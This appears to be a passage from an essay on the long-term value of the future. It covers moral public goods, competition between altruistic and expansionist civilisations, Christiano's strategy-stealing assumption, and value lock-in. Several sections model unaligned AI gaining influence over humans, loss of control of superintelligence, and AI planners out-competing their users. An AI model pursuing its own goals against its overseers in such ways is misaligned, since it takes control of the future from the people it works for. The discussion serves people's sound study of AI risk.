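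Threats could do even more damage. A group might threaten to create something that others find horrible unless they hand over resources, and it might sometimes carry out the threat. *Convergence and Compromise* includes a calculation in which 1 percent of all resources goes to carrying out threats. The future loses only 2 percentage points of its value if the worst things are as bad as the best things are good, but if the worst things are 100 times that bad, the future as a whole is worse than nothing.

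Forethought's later essay on trade, *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), comes closer to Christiano's original question. It takes up his term "moral public good", meaning something that many people want to exist for moral reasons but nobody wants enough to pay for alone. For example, a million people might each own a galaxy. Each values happy civilisations a little, but values simulations of himself a thousand times as much. Acting alone, each would fill his galaxy with copies of himself. If they all agreed to create happy civilisations instead, each would get a million galaxies of something he values a thousandth as much, so each would be a thousand times better off by his own standards.

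This example combines the two stories that Christiano contrasted. Mostly selfish people bargain for what they want, as in the first, and altruistic values direct nearly all the resources, as in the second. This requires only a weak preference that almost everyone shares, not committed altruists. But each person would do even better by breaking the agreement while everyone else kept it, and Forethought found no voluntary contract that reliably solves this problem. It favours governments that can tax people to pay for shared goals. It also warns that people today tend to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money would do. If so, a better bargain would not make them give more. The shared goal might also be bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

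Overall, MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 percent of what it could be, leaving aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale. He had put it below 1 percent in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, and he became more optimistic partly because of the prospect of trade.

### Survival or better values

MacAskill's figure amounts to a 10- to 20-fold loss, close to Christiano's estimate, although MacAskill's figure averages over many possible futures and compares them with the best one achievable. The two men draw nearly opposite lessons from their similar estimates. Christiano wrote that he would work on changing people's values if he thought altruism was unlikely to win. Since he expected it to win, he cared more about avoiding disruptions along the way. He still thought it worthwhile to spread altruism faster, but mostly because doing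 so would make disruptions less likely.

For MacAskill, a future that achieves a tenth of its potential value still leaves most of that value to be gained. Forethought uses an 80 percent chance of survival as an illustration. If a surviving future would achieve 10 percent of its potential value, making survival certain would add 2 percent of the value of the best possible future. Doubling the surviving future's value to 20 percent, with the same chance of survival, would add 8 percent. So a factor of 10, which Christiano called modest, is large enough for improving the future to compete with ensuring survival as a priority. This doesn't settle where a donor's money should go, since preventing a pandemic may be much easier than doubling the value of everything that comes after it.

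Crawford questions Christiano's optimism and thinks we can't tell whether to expect a good future. He argues that preventing extinction is relatively more important if we should expect one, and that preventing enormous suffering is relatively more important if we should not. He therefore recommends better forecasting and actions that would help in many possible futures, such as limiting the technology available to fanatics. Christiano might agree with that last suggestion. He never defined a disruption, but a fanatical group seizing control of a powerful technology would surely count as one.

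Anthis goes further and would shift resources from preventing extinction to improving the lives of future beings. He scored the arguments for and against a good future and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative 40 percent and weakly positive 30 percent. The scores are subjective, and he advises readers to treat them with great caution. He also doubts that selection for patience helps altruism in general, because someone who cares deeply about people alive today may spend everything on them and leave the future to others.

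Anthis considers it circular to answer that humanity should survive first and decide later whether its future is worth having, because the worry is that our descendants will choose badly. He adds that a civilisation spread across many star systems would have no easy way to stop, even if it came to regret what it had become.

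## Whether good values can hold their own in competition

Christiano assumed that someone who wants happy people can compete as hard as someone who wants copies of himself. A year earlier, Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, had considered a similar idea with a tougher competitor. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi writes that Shulman made the first argument of this kind he knows of, and that Christiano elaborated it.

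Shulman expected the two sides to spread almost equally fast, because the Eudaimonians can put off making anyone happy until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can. Each side would send out probes that settle in a star system and build more probes. A probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge. Instructions to create happy lives later might add a billionth to that store. Since the memory is a small part of the probe, the instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than four days' travel at the speed of light and would matter less than ordinary bad luck with meteorites.

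This works only because the reachable universe is finite. Space is expanding, and galaxies beyond some billions of light years recede too fast for any probe to reach them. If there were always more galaxies to claim, the faster side would eventually surround the slower one, however small its advantage in speed.

The Eudaimonians' goal also has to stay unchanged as their probes travel. Animals pass on errors every time they reproduce, but a probe can compare several copies of its instructions and correct any that differ. Its makers can also program it to be more patient than people usually are. One of Shulman's readers objected that somebody still has to pay for a probe that brings them no personal return.

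### What the essay took for granted

Somebody also has to give such machines good goals. On LessWrong, a reader of *Why might the future be good?* pointed out three of Christiano's unstated assumptions. He assumed that humans would build planners with stable values before much more evolution took place, that they would give these planners whatever altruistic values people still had by then, and that the planners would survive competition with short-sighted rivals.

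Christiano thought he had already dealt with the rivals, but he conceded that he had not addressed how values might change in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence. He expected people to handle this, though by "expect" he meant a probability above 50 percent, not 90 percent. His main reason was that "we all want the same outcome", and nobody could yet see the obstacles clearly enough to be confident that they were too hard to overcome.

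That leaves a lot of room for failure in an argument about most of the future's value, especially since selection would not correct a mistake made at the start.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Six years later, *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considered competition between humans and AI. Suppose unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people did not intend, controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99 percent. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, there are 100 equal players. By symmetry, each should expect a hundredth of the eventual influence, so humans should keep 99 percent. Christiano took this argument from Jessica Taylor, another AI alignment researcher.

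Christiano's argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption. This says that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if they can decide later how to use it. This matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, while an AI that wants paperclips does. The name comes from game theory, and the humans don't have to spy on the unaligned AI. Their own AI only has to be as good as its rival at finding strategies.

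Most ways of gaining resources seem easy to copy, since an aligned AI can make the same investments and pay the profits into a different account. A majority can also copy a minority's habit of working with people who share its values, although the minority can't do the reverse. Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to use, and that the interesting work is finding where it fails. He added that a large majority can also simply stop a minority from doing something bad.

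However, the assumed starting position favors humans. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that he mostly worries about people deploying AI without having solved alignment, in which case he would expect unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources.

### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption that good values can hold their own could fail, and considers AI alignment the most important. For example, if every very capable AI inevitably had the goal of making paperclips, building one would greatly help people who wanted paperclips but be terrible for everyone else.

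As of late 2026, developers can influence an AI's values but can't reliably choose them. Christiano warned in 2026 about losing control of superintelligence because he thinks alignment is not yet robust enough. The essay's optimism is justified only if an AI's values hold in situations nobody has tested, for far longer than any company has existed.

Value drift over generations is the failure that history shows most clearly. A sixteenth-century noble with specific wishes for the twenty-first century had almost no way to act on them. In 2013 Christiano treated this imperfect transmission of values as a limit that machines might remove. By 2019 he was fairly relaxed about it, because his own values exist only because earlier generations gave way, and he felt inclined to do the same for the next one. He was about ten times less worried about this than about other kinds of value drift, though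 he had less goodwill towards changes produced by genetic engineering. He also saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, which would make handing over to a new generation optional.

Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. For example, convincing people that they should maximise the complexity of the universe might be easier than convincing them of anything subtle. The group with the simpler values could then grow by persuasion in a way its rivals couldn't copy. Crawford's fanatics have a similar advantage. Christiano accepts that people can change their minds for good reasons, but he wouldn't be reassured if a computer had searched through every possible argument for one that persuaded them.

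Threats also break the symmetry. If 1 percent of the population threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, the other 99 percent cannot make an equivalent threat. Taylor's argument covers contests over a fixed total, as the researcher Lukas Finnveden noted in the comments, but carrying out a threat of destruction would reduce the total. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this problem is, but a successful threat like this would multiply the minority's share by 50.

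### How 1 percent becomes 10

The failure closest to the essay's argument requires no deceit or force. People care about many things besides the distant future. Suppose the AI spends all of its 1 percent on influencing the future, while humans spend a tenth of their 99 percent on it and use the rest to live well now. The AI's share of the influence is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 9.2 percent,

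which Christiano rounds to 10 percent. If humans spent only a hundredth of their resources on the future, the AI would get about half.

Christiano refers back to the 2013 essay and suggests counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. This gives the AI a one-time advantage, because nine tenths of the humans' resources drop out of the competition and the remaining 9.9 percent competes with the AI's 1 percent on equal terms. He adds that a majority might recover some of the loss by taxing savers. But such a tax would also fall on patient altruists, whose saving was supposed to give them influence. Selection for patience could also favor an AI with no interest in enjoying the present, since it could be more patient than almost any human.

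Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about AI alignment, called this treatment "too glib" in a comment on the post. He argued that if people would wish, after reflection, that they had given the long term much more weight, even a one-time loss could lose much of the universe's potential value. Christiano replied that he did worry about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to mess it up. He was particularly concerned that they might give their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This would be worse than spending those resources on holidays, because it would also increase the AI's share. If humans gave the AI 10 of their 99 percentage points and spent a tenth of the remaining 89 on the future, the AI would have about 55 percent of the influence.

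Dai also doubted that humans could use strategies they didn't understand. Someone playing chess against a superhuman machine may know that it is gaining better positions, but she can't match it unless she lets her own machine choose every move. An AI that relies on its user's judgement about what is worth acquiring might lose in the same way to one that makes its own long-term plans. Christiano answered that the user could leave the moves to her AI, asking it to gain influence she can use later and to make sure she stays in control. This would work only if the AI could plan as well as any rival and still leave its user in charge, so it depends on solving alignment.

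### Rivals who won't bargain

Good values might still lose to competitors even if people solve alignment and know how to give those values to AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this possibility in a 2025 talk, where he separated two problems that writers on competition often treat as one.

Some competition leaves everyone worse off. Two countries may build huge arsenals because each fears the other, though both would rather keep small ones and spend the money elsewhere. Similarly, civilisations racing to reach the next galaxy may burn whole star systems as fuel. Since nobody wants these outcomes, the parties could agree to avoid them, and better technology may help them keep their promises. Even a utilitarian and a machine whose goal is to make paperclips could make such a deal, because burning the stars destroys resources that both could use.

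Locusts have nothing to gain from the deal. If burning a galaxy lets them reach the next one slightly sooner, they will burn it, because they have no other use for it. Shulman's figure of one part in a trillion doesn't settle this case because it measures only the burden of carrying extra instructions. Leaving galaxies unburned could be a much larger disadvantage. He thought the Eudaimonians would also burn resources at first, while a little extra speed could still win them many galaxies, and would stop as the universe filled up. That might let them keep pace, but if burning makes a large difference to speed, much less would remain to turn into happy lives.

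The outcome also depends on whether the Eudaimonians can defend the territory they reach. Attackers would have to send everything across enormous distances, which may favour the defenders. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80 percent, and therefore expected unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by about a fifth. Carlsmith was struck by how often people told him they were confident about space warfare.

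A rival less strange than a locust can also have an advantage. If it is willing to lie, or never considers whether its methods cause suffering, it can use strategies that a decent competitor would refuse. A world of locusts might have some value, since they would need intelligence to build spaceships, and nobody knows whether that kind of intelligence brings consciousness. Carlsmith still thinks the risk is too high to let competition run without limits.

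In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) expects locust-like values to appear without anybody designing them. He predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants, biological or artificial, will knowingly value having more descendants. Humans have inherited a jumble of desires that tended to produce children in the environments where those desires evolved. A mind that knowingly aimed to have descendants could pursue that aim in any environment, so selection should favour such minds. Laws wouldn't prevent this, because if a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at winning its approval. Altruism is subject to selection too. Someone who builds a useful bridge helps everybody, but if the effort leaves her with fewer descendants than her rivals, later generations will contain fewer people inclined to build bridges.

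Christiano's altruist would also see that descendants are useful, and would have as many as the competition required. She behaves differently from Hanson's descendants only once she starts spending resources on creating happy people. In Shulman's race, she can wait until every galaxy has been claimed, and if defence is easy, she loses nothing by spending after that. If the competition never ends, she must either postpone creating happy people indefinitely or fall behind whenever she creates some. Much therefore depends on whether the competition ends, and on how soon good planners appear, because selection will act directly on what machines want for as long as they plan as poorly as people do.

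### Open competition or value lock-in

Hanson thinks the only way to avoid this is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, and would work only until the civilisation met competitive aliens. He expects a society that clings to its old values to decay, and he doesn't think the result would be worth it.

This leaves a difficult choice between a multipolar outcome and value lock-in. In a multipolar outcome, many actors hold power and none can control the rest, so selection can keep changing what they value. Value lock-in keeps one set of values in control of the future for a very long time, along with any mistakes they contain.

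Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is agriculture. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Modern life may seem freer from such pressures partly because technology changes too fast for selection to catch up. If progress eventually slows, selection will have more time to work.

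Assadi describes three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are competitive but harmful. Independent actors could agree on limits, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s when they drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one place each day. Or defence could be so strong that a community can ignore its rivals, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before farmers had ships that could reach them. If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, then

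P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

Someone who sets each of these probabilities at one half must give an evolutionary future at least a one in eight chance. To get that lower bound below 1 percent, they would need to be about 80 percent confident at every step that the protection will exist.

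For most of history, even a world government could not have made a civilisation's values permanent, since rulers die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi cites a 2022 paper on lock-in by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman to explain how AI that can do almost all human work might change this. Such an AI needn't age or die, and its operators could copy it. Error correction could preserve complicated values in more detail than any written constitution. If the AI's goals drifted anyway, somebody could restore an earlier version.

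These reasons make lock-in look technically possible, but they are about preserving values, and developers still have trouble instilling the right ones. Restoring an earlier version also requires someone who notices the drift, still considers it a mistake, and has the power to reverse it. And a government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that Earth will remain habitable.

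The same methods would also preserve a tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its elites would have no freer country to compare it with, and it could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind a rival. Assadi therefore suggests that coordination between independent powers may be a more promising aim than world government.

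Carlsmith also considers restrictions short of full control. People might leave most competition alone and forbid only the creation of agents with locust-like values, or limit how fast anyone may expand. He finds even these limits frightening, because whoever enforces them has to stop new rivals before they become powerful, and could do the same to people who merely want something different.
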